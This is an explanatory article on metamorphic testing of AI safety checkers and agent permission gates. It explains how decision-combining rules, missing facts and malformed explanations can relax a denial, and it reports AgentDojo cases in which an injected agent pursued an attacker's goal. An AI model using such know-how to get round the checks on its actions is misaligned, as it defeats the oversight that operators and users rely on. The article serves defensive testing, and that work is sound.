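# Metamorphic testing of safety checkers and guardrails for AI systems

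## Safety checkers, and testing without a known right answer

A safety checker, or guardrail, is a component that decides whether an input, output or action of an AI system may pass. Developers use checkers to block dangerous requests to a chatbot, block harmful replies from it, or control an AI agent's access to the tools it uses to edit records, send messages and run commands. Metamorphic testing is a way to test a checker, or any other software, without a list of right answers. The tester changes a case in a known way and checks whether the results for the original and changed cases are related as expected. For example, if a checker requires human review for a request to delete one customer record, it must not allow a request to delete all of them without review.

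### Rules and trained models

Some safety checkers apply written rules, and others are trained models. A gate is a rule-based checker that decides whether an agent's action can run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple gate. Users write rules that deny a command, ask for confirmation, or allow it. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies every command beginning with "aws" therefore blocks "aws s3 ls" even if the user has another rule allowing that exact command. The program enforces these rules independently of the language model, so a prompt that changes what the agent attempts doesn't change which commands the gate allows.

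Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, built a more demanding gate. Their agent must attach a structured explanation to each tool call, with fields such as the tool, the resource, the expected effect and the risk. The gate treats these fields as unverified claims and compares them with facts that the server holds independently, such as a record of the user's request, the current policy and the contents of the call. Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 records. The agent's call fetches 80, and its explanation also gives 80. These numbers meet the gate's requirement that the call stay within the claim and the claim within the request. If the explanation gives 50 but the call fetches 80, the gate denies the call. Uncertain or incomplete claims go to a person for review. The gate therefore has three possible decisions, from least to most restrictive: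 allow, review and deny.

A guardrail model is a safety checker that is itself a trained model. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with 3 billion parameters. It takes an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question (does this content promote physical violence?) and the text or image to judge. The model computes one raw number for "yes" and one for "no", and a standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

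$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

The operator then picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Other guardrail models give a label directly. The model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe.

A tester can read a gate's rules and expect the same decision for the same case every time. A guardrail model learns its decision boundary in training, so the tester has no written rules to read, and the model misclassifies some cases. One product can use both kinds of checker. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

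### The test-oracle problem

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the correct output. Testers call the source of that correct output an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test-oracle problem as the difficulty of telling a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Safety checkers have this problem because, for nearly all the inputs they will receive, nobody has written down the correct decision.

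A gate's rules are there to read, but that only partly solves this problem. Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios with an exact expected decision for each, and their gate matched all of them. But they derived the expected decisions from the same specification that the gate implements, so a mistake in the specification would appear on both sides and no test would fail. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a measure of conformance. The scenarios also cover very few of the possible cases. The gate makes 18 comparisons, each with four possible results (match, soft mismatch, hard mismatch, unknown), which gives up to $4^{18}$, or about 69 billion, combinations, and different requests could lead to the same combination. Many of those combinations cannot occur, but too many remain for anyone to write out the right decision for each.

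Guardrail models are harder to test because people disagree about the right answers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, they changed the harmful-or-harmless label on 27.5% of them. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers deliberately picked borderline prompts that a strong guardrail model had got wrong. Everyday traffic should therefore show much less disagreement, although testers most need an answer for the borderline prompts.

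Some of this disagreement can be fixed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts cases where language models used as annotators disagreed into mistakes (labelling the prompt instead of the response), ambiguous policies, and differences in values. More careful labelling removes the mistakes and a clearer policy removes some of the ambiguity, but there may be no right answer where values differ.

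The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much the same model's score can depend on how a benchmark defines a correct label. The largest Qwen3Guard model can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode gets an F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one figure, of 91.4, against 76.0 for loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, at 82.8 against 68.9. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds that annotators working from cautious definitions tend to mark borderline prompts as harmful, so a guardrail model that rightly passes them appears to miss harm.

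Cost is also a problem, because language models are so sensitive to phrasing that real confidence would take tests on millions of inputs, more than anyone can pay people to label (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

Safety checkers are in one respect easier to test than the systems they guard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of testing agents to the fact that one query can produce many different, equally acceptable responses. A checker returns one of a few decisions, so a tester can see whether two of them match without any judgement. The remaining difficulty is that the tester doesn't know which decision is correct.

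### Relations in place of answers

The sine function is the standard example of testing without a known right answer. Suppose a program computes sin *x* to a hundred digits, and a tester wants to check its output for *x* = 1.234. Doing this by hand is impractical, but sin *x* = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. The tester can therefore run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.908) and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program is wrong without knowing the sine of either number. *MetaSpace* (2026) uses the same example to justify its tests of spatial reasoning in agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings.

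The rule that the two outputs must be equal is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how outputs must compare when their inputs are related in a known way. The original input, 1.234, is the source case, and the input derived from it is the follow-up case. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* after observing that testers usually threw away passing tests, although these can be used to construct new ones. In one of their examples, a faulty search program correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but fails on the neighbouring entries 18 and 40. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey 93 studies that apply the method to language models or use language models to automate it.

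The record-summary call from before can be used to test a safety checker this way. In the source case, the call fetches 80 records and its explanation truthfully claims 80. The follow-up case is the same call with the claim changed to 50. The relation requires the checker's decision on the follow-up to be at least as restrictive as its decision on the source. The tester doesn't need to know whether the correct decision on the source case is allow or review, which could depend on how risky the tool is. If the checker sends the truthful version to review and allows the contradictory one, it has a fault.

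Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing agents trained by trial and error, write the general form as

$$\forall x, \forall y:\quad r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here *P* is the program under test, *x* and *y* are two inputs, $r_i$ is a relation between inputs and $r_o$ is a relation between outputs. In words, whenever the inputs stand in relation $r_i$, the outputs must stand in relation $r_o$. For the sine program, $r_i$ is "*y* equals π − *x*" and $r_o$ is equality. For the gate, $r_i$ is "*y* is *x* with a contradiction added" and $r_o$ is "the second decision is at least as restrictive as the first". If the tester also has a transformation *t* that turns any source case into a suitable follow-up, so that *y* = *t*(*x*), a computer can produce follow-up cases in bulk. For Terragni, the attraction is that someone thinks up the relation once and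 can then use it to check as many pairs as the machine can run.

The output relation can be something other than equality. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, gives the example of a database query whose conditions are joined by "or". Removing a condition can shrink the results or leave them unchanged, but it must not add new entries. Relations for safety checkers often have this one-sided form.

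The same review does not count running one input through several versions of a program as a metamorphic relation, because there is only one input. Comparing a stricter checker with a looser one on the same case is a test of this kind, but Zhu and Wang list it among their metamorphic checks. The disagreement matters little. If the checker's configuration is treated as part of the input, the same case under two configurations becomes two inputs, and the comparison fits the review's definition.

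### What a violation proves and a pass does not

Let *f* be the function that the program *P* is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of *f*. If *P* is correct, then *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) = *f*(*y*), so the outputs of *P* satisfy $r_o$ just as those of *f* do. If the outputs of *P* break $r_o$, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation alone is not enough to tell which. For example, when a guardrail model blocks a sentence and passes an exact paraphrase of it, either label could be wrong.

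All this assumes that the relation really is a property of *f*, which is a large assumption for text. Zheng and colleagues offer a relation for a program that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative: changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. The relation is sound for these three labels but would be false for a program that gives one to five stars. Terragni reports on about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, using 36 relations from a collection of 191. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, about 62% were genuine. Some false alarms came from paraphrases that had shifted the meaning, and others from pairs of outputs that differed but were both acceptable. A checker has only a short list of possible decisions, which removes most of the second problem but not the first. If a gate's inputs are typed fields,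 a tester can be sure that the added contradiction really is a contradiction, so a violation is close to proof of a fault, whereas a violation on free text is only a good reason to investigate.

A pass proves much less. The tester has tried only some pairs, so the relation may fail on others, as Chen and colleagues stress in their 2018 review. Even if the relation holds for every input, that is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a program that returns exactly half the sine of its input satisfies sin *x* = sin(π − *x*), sin(−*x*) = −sin *x* and sin(*x* + 2π) = sin *x*, and its output stays between −1 and 1. Yet its answers are all wrong except where the sine is zero. A single expected-outcome test, which states the exact answer for a case such as sin(π/2) = 1, exposes the error.

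Like the half-sine program, a safety checker can be wrong and still satisfy a metamorphic relation. A checker that denies everything satisfies any relation of the form "at least as restrictive as before", and so does one that allows everything. Testers therefore need expected-outcome tests as well as relations.

The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six programs in which three to six varied relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle would have caught. The choice of relation also matters. One group used metamorphic testing on C compilers and found a single fault in GCC. A later group tried a different, very simple relation on GCC and LLVM, both widely used compilers, and found over a hundred. These results come from ordinary programs and may not apply to safety checkers.

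### Two meanings of "mutation"

Writers on testing use the word "mutation" for two unrelated things, and work on safety checkers involves both.

"Mutation" can mean a change to the test input. Zhu and Wang use "hard mutation" for a change that introduces a contradiction into a case, such as stating that a call fetches 50 records when it fetches 80. A soft mutation introduces only uncertainty or a gap in the evidence, so the case needs review. The word has a similar meaning in work on defending language models against attacks. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes JailGuard, a detector that generates mutated variants of a prompt and treats widely diverging responses as a sign of attack.

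In the other sense, a mutation is a change to the program. Unlike a hard mutation, which tests the checker, this kind tests the test suite. The tester copies the checker, deliberately adds one fault, such as deleting the line that compares record counts, and runs the suite. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" this program mutant. If every test passes, the suite can't detect that fault. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this technique to AI agents and measures how good the tests are by the share of mutants they kill.

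Distinguishing a change to the program from a change to the test input takes some care when the checker is a learned model. *AgentAssay* counts an agent's prompts, tool settings and choice of model as part of its "source code". By that standard, the policy question given to a model like Shieldstral is part of the checker, so rewording it produces a program mutant. Rewording the content being judged changes the test input, even though the model receives both texts in the same request.

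## How decisions are ranked and combined

"At least as restrictive" is meaningful only if the decisions are ordered. Whether a checker satisfies the relation then depends largely on how it combines the results of its separate checks. The gate that Zhu and Wang described in July 2026 is a convenient case to study because its combining rule fits on one line, and the properties that testers rely on can be proved from it briefly.

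### What the gate compares

Each tool call comes with an explanation that gives the tool, the expected effect, the risk, the kind of request the agent is serving, the policy rules it relies on and its uncertainty. The expected effect covers the operation, target, maximum number of records and destination. The agent must also declare any untrusted material in its context, such as a web page. The explanation includes digests (short cryptographic fingerprints) of the request, the policy and the call, so that the gate can detect an outdated explanation.

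Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may have planted instructions in a document the agent read or in a tool's description, and that the same manipulated model wrote both the call and the explanation. The gate therefore looks up the facts itself on the server: what the user's request authorises, which tools exist and how risky they are, which ones this request may use, what the current policy requires, and whether untrusted content is present.

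The first of these facts comes from a separate layer. Zhu and Wang's *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes an "intent certificate", a short-lived record that the server derives only from the user's authenticated message. If the user asks to see this period's records and a summary of any anomalies, the certificate covers reading and summarising. It doesn't cover exporting, even if an attachment contains an instruction to export every record. The certificate can narrow the application's standing permissions but can't extend them.

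Each of the gate's 18 comparisons has one of four results:

- A match means that the claim agrees with the facts.
- A hard result means that something contradicts a fact critical to execution, such as the tool, the target or the destination.
- A soft result is a reason for a person to look, without proof of anything wrong. The agent may have declared high uncertainty, for example, or left out part of the policy basis.
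- An unknown result means that the gate lacks a value it needs for the comparison.

For a numeric limit, the gate requires

$$b(x) \le b(e) \le b(C)$$

where *x* is the call, *e* the explanation and *C* the certificate. The truthful record-summary call satisfied this rule with 80 ≤ 80 ≤ 100. The same rule applies to sets of data fields, with "is a subset of" in place of "≤". A limit on something the call doesn't involve, such as an amount of money on a search, is also a hard result.

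Two of the fields, uncertainty and risk level, can only make the gate stricter. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the call goes to review. If it understates the risk level, the result is soft and the server's own risk level still applies.

A missing fact affects only the comparisons that need it. If the server can't load the certificate's record limit, the record comparison is unknown, but a mismatched tool name still counts as hard. Otherwise one malformed record on the server could hide a contradiction somewhere else.

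### From comparisons to a decision

Zhu and Wang map the four results into the decision order (allow, review, deny) with a function *s*:

$$s(\text{match}) = \text{allow}, \quad s(\text{soft}) = s(\text{unknown}) = \text{review}, \quad s(\text{hard}) = \text{deny}$$

A high-risk tool adds a "review" of its own, written *r*(*t*), even if every comparison matches. For any other tool *r*(*t*) is "allow". The decision of the claim check, $d_E$, is the most restrictive item on the whole list:

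$$d_E = \max\{s(v_1), \ldots, s(v_{18}), r(t)\}$$

A single hard result therefore means denial, however many other comparisons match. The gate then combines the claim check with two other controls in the same way:

$$d^* = \max\{d_0, d_E, d_X\}$$

Here $d_0$ is baseline authorization, which determines whether the application's credentials and the current policy permit such a call at all. The last term, $d_X$, is effect control, which concerns the consequences of the action. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies controls of this kind. A write becomes a draft for a person to approve unless policy explicitly permits direct execution. For a risky write, the server can also calculate the impact in advance and take a single fingerprint of the call and its impact. If the fingerprint no longer matches at execution, the server refuses the write.

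An action runs only when $d^*$ is "allow". A decision of "review" creates a draft. If a person approves the draft, the system reloads all the facts and decides again, since the policy or the records may have changed while the draft was waiting. But the formula has no term for approval, so taken literally, it returns "review" again for a high-risk tool even after a person has approved the draft. An implementation therefore needs a step outside the formula that lets approval relax "review" to "allow". Zhu and Wang evaluated only the creation of drafts, so their tests don't cover this step.

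### One export call by hand

Zhu and Wang give a sample explanation for an export. In it, the agent claims it will use the `records.export` tool on one collection, export at most 50 records and send them to the user as a download. It rates the risk as high and cites a policy rule that requires review. Suppose the call itself exports 40 records and the certificate allows 50.

The record comparison is a match, since 40 ≤ 50 ≤ 50. Suppose the other claims agree with the facts too. Then $d_E$ is still "review" rather than "allow", because the policy requires review for exports and the tool is high risk. If baseline authorization also returns "review" and effect control returns "allow", then $d^*$ is the maximum of the three decisions, which is "review".

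The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Record comparison | $d_E$ | $d^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ≤ 50 ≤ 50: match | review | review |
| Claim lowered to 30 | 40 ≤ 30 is false: hard | deny | deny |
| Call and claim both raised to 200 | 200 ≤ 50 is false: hard | deny | deny |
| Claim gives no limit | unknown | review | review |
| Server can't load the certificate's limit | unknown | review | review |
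| Effect control returns "deny" | match | review | deny |

In the third row, the explanation accurately describes the call, and the problem appears only in the comparison with the certificate. The two unknown results don't change the decision, because the export was already going to review. For a low-risk tool with no review requirement, the unmodified call would be allowed, and either change would send it to review.

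### Why an extra check can't loosen the gate

Write allow, review and deny as 0, 1 and 2. The largest number on a list is at least as large as every number on it, so $d^*$ is at least as restrictive as $d_0$ and as $d_X$. If baseline authorization denies a call, nothing the agent writes in its explanation can rescue it. The argument also covers a fourth check. Adding a number to a list can raise the maximum or leave it alone, so

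$$\max\{d_0, d_E, d_X, d_{new}\} \ge \max\{d_0, d_E, d_X\}$$

and the new check can't widen the agent's authority. Besides arithmetic, the proof needs one fact about the code: no field of the explanation may have a route around the maximum, such as an override flag.

The second property, which concerns evidence, is that replacing a matching comparison with a soft, unknown or hard result can't lower $d_E$ or $d^*$ if everything else is fixed. $d_E$ is the maximum of a list to which a match contributes 0 and any of the other results contributes 1 or 2, so the replacement can't lower it. The same reasoning applies to $d^*$, because $d_E$ is one of the numbers it is computed from.

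This second property applies only when the original result is a match. If an unknown result replaces a hard one, the decision can drop from deny to review. The property also assumes that everything else stays fixed, but a tester changes fields, and one field can affect several comparisons. For example, the gate compares the call's operation with both the explanation and the certificate, so changing the operation could make one comparison worse and the other better. Starting from an aligned case, in which every claim agrees with the facts, avoids this problem because none of these comparisons can improve. Zhu and Wang start from aligned cases when they test hard mutations in their suite of 232 metamorphic checks.

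Other designers of agent controls have arrived at much the same rule. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) applies it to sequences of tools, combining each control by maximum, minimum or intersection, so appending a tool can only preserve or tighten the controls. When a tool is added to an approved chain, a reviewer therefore needs to assess only that tool. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), only the owner's policy can make a call eligible to run. A policy attached to the agent may narrow that permission, and any applicable prohibition stops the call.

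### Testing all 27 combinations

Three controls with three possible decisions each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and Zhu and Wang's test program tries every one. One combination gives "allow", seven give "review" and nineteen give "deny". The function that takes the maximum has no other inputs, so testing all 27 combinations is as good as a proof.

However, the check covers only that function. It can't show that the three input decisions were right, or that the program that executes actions calls the function and follows its result. Zhu and Wang state this limit explicitly. Their integration study recorded the claim check's decision and turned every call that got through into a draft, so it never executed an action based on $d^*$.

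A fault in the surrounding code could undo the guarantee even if all 27 combinations passed. The gate normally sends a malformed explanation to review. If the code returned "review" as soon as it found a format error, an attacker could turn a denial into a review by breaking the format on purpose. Zhu and Wang test this path separately. With a policy denial in force on the server, the gate denied all 8 well-formed claims, all 8 malformed ones, and all 8 cases that combined a format error with a real contradiction.

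### Combining rules that can relax a decision

Researchers studied these questions long before AI agents, in work on access control, which determines which users may open which files. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) describe a policy with two rules for access to a log in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*. One rule denies doctors and the other permits everyone. When a doctor asks for the log, both rules apply, and the outcome depends on how the system combines them.

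| Combining rule | Deny rule listed first | Permit rule listed first |
|---|---|---|
| First applicable rule wins | deny | permit |
| Any permit wins | permit | permit |
| Most restrictive rule wins | deny | deny |

Suppose the policy starts with only the deny rule, and an administrator adds the permit rule. If the first applicable rule decides, doctors are still denied when the permit rule is added at the bottom, but they gain access when it is added at the top. If a permit overrides any deny, they gain access in either case. An added rule can therefore widen authority under both of these combining rules, so the first property fails.

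The second property separates the two. "Any permit wins" takes the minimum where Zhu and Wang take the maximum. Raising one number on a list can't lower the minimum, so worse evidence never relaxes the decision. This does little to make a safety checker reliable, since a call with a false record count would pass as long as the tool name matched.

"First applicable rule wins" can also fail the second property, because losing a piece of evidence may stop a rule from applying. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi show this with the same log. When the deny rule comes first, it rejects a request that lists the role of doctor. If the request omits the role, the deny rule no longer applies and the request falls through to the permit rule. They call a policy language "safe" if omitting facts can never gain access that the full request would not, and they prove that a core subset of XACML, a standard language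 for access policies, is unsafe.

The direction that "monotonic" refers to is worth checking in each paper. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a combining rule monotonic if adding a sub-policy can never turn a grant into a refusal. By this definition, "any permit wins" is monotonic and "any deny wins" is not, which is the reverse of what a safety checker needs. They aimed to describe how easy policies are to reason about, and they say that the properties a language should have depend on the context.

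Current coding agents use several rules for combining decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so the most restrictive matching rule applies. If the agent joins several commands on one line, a deny rule that matches any of them blocks the whole line, and the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. OpenAI says that its agent Codex also applies the most restrictive matching decision.

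Docker's *Permissions* page gives a different order for its agents: deny, then allow, then ask. A matching allow rule therefore overrides a matching ask rule. Docker also merges the user's own rules with those in the agent's configuration, which a stranger may have written. A deny rule from either source blocks the action, but if the user's rules ask for confirmation before every `git push` and the agent's configuration allows `git push`, the push runs without a prompt.

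According to OpenCode's *Permissions* documentation, the last matching rule applies. The first rule in the sample configuration requires the user's approval for all shell commands, and later rules allow two harmless Git commands and deny `git push`. If the first rule were moved to the end, `git push` would require approval instead of being denied.

None of this is necessarily a mistake. People want to write a broad rule and then add exceptions, which is impossible if the most restrictive rule always takes precedence. But a tester who expects added rules never to relax a decision would report intended behaviour in Docker or OpenCode as a fault. For Docker, the tester could use the narrower relation that adding a deny rule never relaxes a decision. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, lets policy authors choose between two ways to combine policies. "Require" allows an action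 only if both policies do, and "grant" allows it if either does. A tester can use this choice to predict whether adding a policy may tighten or relax the result.

### When a rule doesn't apply

Even under "any deny wins", adding a rule can relax a decision if rules can be "not applicable". Suppose no rule applies to a request, and the system refuses such requests by default. If someone adds a permit rule that applies, the request goes through. Crampton and Morisset (2012) explain why in *PTaCL*, a policy language they designed. "Any deny wins" picks the most restrictive result when the results are ranked "not applicable", permit, deny, from least to most restrictive. A system that treats "not applicable" as a refusal moves it to the restrictive end, so an added rule is no longer guaranteed to leave the enforced decision at least as restrictive as before. First-applicable is worse behaved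 because its result depends on the sequence of the rules, so no ranking of the decisions can turn it into a maximum or a minimum.

Zhu and Wang's gate avoids the problem because each of its three controls always returns a decision, and a comparison without facts counts as "review". Claude Code has the problem by design. In its manual mode, a command that changes files normally prompts the user, and an allow rule is meant to remove that prompt. In Claude Code, the property holds only for cases that some rule already matches.

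Silence also gives people a reason to withhold information. In Crampton and Morisset's example, employees of company A may read its confidential files unless they also work for its competitor B. Someone who works for both is denied access, but she can read the files if she is able to hide her job at B. They call this an attribute-hiding attack. Their *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) also classifies XACML as non-monotonic and defines a monotonic model in the same style.

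If missing information leaves it unclear whether a rule applies, *PTaCL* works out the decision with and without the rule and keeps both results. It grants access only if every decision in the set is "allow". Crampton and Morisset prove that, for suitably restricted rule conditions, removing information from a request either leaves the set of decisions unchanged or adds to it. Added decisions can turn an "allow" into a refusal but never the reverse, so a person can't gain access by hiding information. The simplest version of this result assumes that the system supplying the attributes returns all of a person's employers or none of them, because if she can hide employer B and still show employer A, nothing appears to be missing.

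*PTaCL* refuses such cases, while Zhu and Wang's gate sends them to a person. With that gate, anyone who could make the server lose the one fact that exposes a contradiction could turn a denial into a request for approval, and the outcome would depend on whether the reviewer noticed.

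## Comparing a stricter checker with a looser one

Developers often have two versions of a safety checker and intend one to be stricter. A vendor may offer a strict mode and a loose mode, or a bank may add its own checks to a general-purpose gate. A tester may not know the right decision for a given call, but if the looser version denies it, the stricter version must deny it too. The strictness relation states this for the whole decision order. With allow, review and deny written as 0, 1 and 2,

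$$\text{strict}(x) \ge \text{loose}(x) \quad \text{for every case } x$$

If two checkers can each allow, review or deny a call, there are nine possible pairs of decisions. Six satisfy the relation. The other three violate it: the stricter checker allows a call that the looser one reviews, allows a call that the looser one denies, or reviews a call that the looser one denies.

### When the relation must hold

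Suppose both gates return the most restrictive result from their comparisons, and the stricter gate runs all of the looser gate's comparisons plus a few more. The relation then holds, because extra results can't make the final result less restrictive. It also holds if the stricter gate tightens a shared comparison, for example by lowering a record limit from 100 to 50, because that can't make the comparison's result less restrictive.

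All this assumes that an unchanged comparison gives the same result in both gates, which requires both to read the call the same way and look up the same facts.

### Stricter-looking rules that permit more

When one of these assumptions fails, a checker that looks stricter can actually be looser. Exceptions are a common cause. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate for agents' tool calls, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

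AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which an agent may apply a bulk discount to any order of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited edition. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This makes the rule looser, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter, because the exception now covers fewer orders. For example, the new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule denied.

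Replacing one check with another can also break the relation. Suppose gate A compares the number of records in a call with the number the agent claims, and gate B compares it with the number the user authorised.

| Call fetches | Agent claims | User authorised | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 100 | deny | allow |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | allow | deny |

Neither gate is stricter than the other. Replacing A's check with B's makes the gate allow the call in the first row, though a developer may see the change as an improvement because the user's authorisation is better evidence than the agent's claim. A gate that runs both checks denies both calls.

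Differences in parsing can also make a stricter gate return a milder verdict than a looser one. If the stricter gate stops at a format error and sends the call to review, a looser gate with no format check may still find a contradiction and deny the call. Zhu and Wang avoid this by comparing whatever fields they can still read in a malformed explanation.

Stricter rules on evidence can also make a checker accept a claim it would otherwise reject. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a language for recording research claims, the evidence for them and the objections to them, so that a program can check whether each claim stands. In the paper's running example, an experiment supports the claim that a method improves accuracy, but a later result defeats that argument because the improvement vanished on different data. If a stricter evidence policy excludes the later result,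 the objection is removed too, and the claim counts as justified.

He and Liu prove that tightening the evidence policy can only remove evidence, arguments and objections. But removing an objection can improve a claim's standing, so their checker reports "evidence-blocked" for any claim whose status might depend on the excluded material. They also prove that any claim the checker still reports as justified would be justified if the excluded material were restored.

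When some of the evidence a safety checker uses counts against an action, making the checker stricter about evidence can make it more permissive about the action. For example, a payment gate that stops accepting unverified fraud reports can approve payments that those reports would have blocked.

### Running the comparison

The test itself is short:

1. Choose two checkers and write down why one should be at least as restrictive as the other. If the stricter one replaces a check or changes an exception, the relation may not apply.
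2. Run both on the same cases with the same stored facts. If the policy or the user's authorisation changes between the two runs, a difference may have nothing to do with the checkers.
3. Convert each decision to 0, 1 or 2 and look for cases where the stricter checker has the lower number.
4. Report each such case with both decisions and the results of the individual comparisons, so that a developer can see where the checkers diverged.

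The test program should record a crash as an error. If it records crashes as denials, a strict checker that crashes on every case passes the whole test.

Zhu and Wang ran this test on their 136 scenarios, which cover 8 kinds of task with 17 versions each. Of the 17 versions, one is an aligned case, 12 contain a hard contradiction and 4 need review for a softer reason. The stricter checker was their full gate. The looser one, which they call "payload-bound", compares the agent's explanation with the call but not with the user's authorisation, the current policy or the record of untrusted content. If the call and the explanation both specify 200 records but the user authorised 100, the payload-bound checker finds nothing wrong. The full gate was at least as restrictive in all 136 scenarios. These comparisons account for 136 of the 232 metamorphic checks in their suite.

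### What the relation leaves out

Zhu and Wang also ran two simpler configurations on the same cases. "Free-form justification" accepts any explanation that isn't empty. "Schema only" requires the right fields in the right format but doesn't check them against any facts. All four configurations require at least a review for high-risk tools. The table gives the share of the 96 hard cases that each configuration allowed and its decisions on all 136 cases, derived from the published rates.

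| Configuration | Hard cases allowed | Allow | Review | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form justification | 60 (62.5%) | 85 | 51 | 0 |
| Schema only | 55 (57.3%) | 65 | 63 | 8 |
| Payload-bound | 35 (36.5%) | 45 | 51 | 40 |
| Full gate | 0 (0%) | 5 | 35 | 96 |

The table shows that the payload-bound version allowed 45 of the 136 cases. On those, the full gate would have passed the strictness check whatever it decided, because no decision is less restrictive than "allow". Only the other 91 checks could have failed. A more demanding test would use cases that the looser checker reviews or denies.

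It also gives the size of the difference, which a passing strictness test does not, because any checker passes when compared with an identical copy of itself. Here the full gate was more restrictive on 61 cases and gave the same decision on 75. It denied 56 hard cases, of which the payload-bound version allowed 35 and sent 21 to review. It also sent to review 5 softer cases that the payload-bound version allowed.

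But falling totals can't replace the case-by-case comparison. A new gate could deny 20 of the 35 hard cases that the payload-bound version allows, but allow 5 hard cases that the payload-bound version denies. The number of hard cases allowed would fall from 35 to 20, which looks like progress, and only the strictness relation would show the 5 relaxed decisions. The totals also require someone to label which cases are hard, while the relation needs no such labels.

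Counting only the allowed cases can also hide a difference. In Zhu and Wang's integration study, every call that the checker allowed or sent to review became a draft. All 48 hard cases became drafts under free-form justification, 44 under schema only, 28 under the payload-bound version and none under the full gate. The payload-bound version let 58% of these cases reach the draft stage, although it allowed only 36.5% of the hard cases in the larger set.

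Zhu and Wang found a starker example with banking tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. In 12 of the 23 proposed calls, the agent pursued an attacker's goal instead of the user's. The three looser configurations sent all 12 to review, because the tools were high risk anyway, while the full gate denied them. A score that counted only allowed attacks would be zero for all four configurations. The change from review to denial matters more the more often a human reviewer would have approved the attack, which they did not test.

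### Removing checks on purpose

A tester who has only one checker can make a looser one by switching off part of it. The researchers He and Liu did this with LARA. Its checker accepts or rejects a whole program, which is the written set of claims, evidence and objections, before working out which claims stand. They ran the full checker and three weakened versions on 655 inputs, some with planted defects.

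| Check removed | Newly accepted programs |
|---|---|
| Every argument must answer its mandatory questions, such as whether a trial was randomised | 18, all with incomplete arguments |
| Contradictory arguments must come with a declared objection | 5, all missing such an objection |
| The same scan for missing objections, plus the check that each declared objection is a legitimate one | The same kind of defect in 5, and invalid objections in 32 |

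Each removed check could only reject programs, so removing it could only turn a rejection into an acceptance. If a program had gone from accepted to rejected, that would have revealed a mistake in the experiment. Apart from the newly accepted programs, all outcomes stayed the same.

So the direction of the differences was certain in advance, and the experiment is useful because it shows which defects each check stops. The counts don't show how common such defects are in real research, because He and Liu planted the defects. The experiment also shows why a tester must specify which output a relation covers. Removing a check never makes LARA reject more programs, but removing evidence can make a claim's status better or worse.

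The same technique would work on a gate that takes the most restrictive result. Switching off one comparison at a time in Zhu and Wang's gate would give 18 looser gates, and the cases on which each differs from the full gate would show what the missing comparison contributes. If a case has two contradictions, switching off only one of the comparisons that detect them would make no difference, because the other would still cause the gate to deny the call. To isolate a comparison, the tester needs cases in which only that comparison finds a contradiction.

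### Proving the relation for every request

A finite test can miss a violation that lies between its cases. In the discount example, a tester might try orders of 20 and 300 limited-edition items. Both rules refuse a discount on the 20-item order because it is under 50 items, and on the 300-item order because of the exception. The new rule is looser only for limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, which the test doesn't include.

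For some policy languages, a program can check every possible request at once. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built to compare the policies that control access to its cloud services. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

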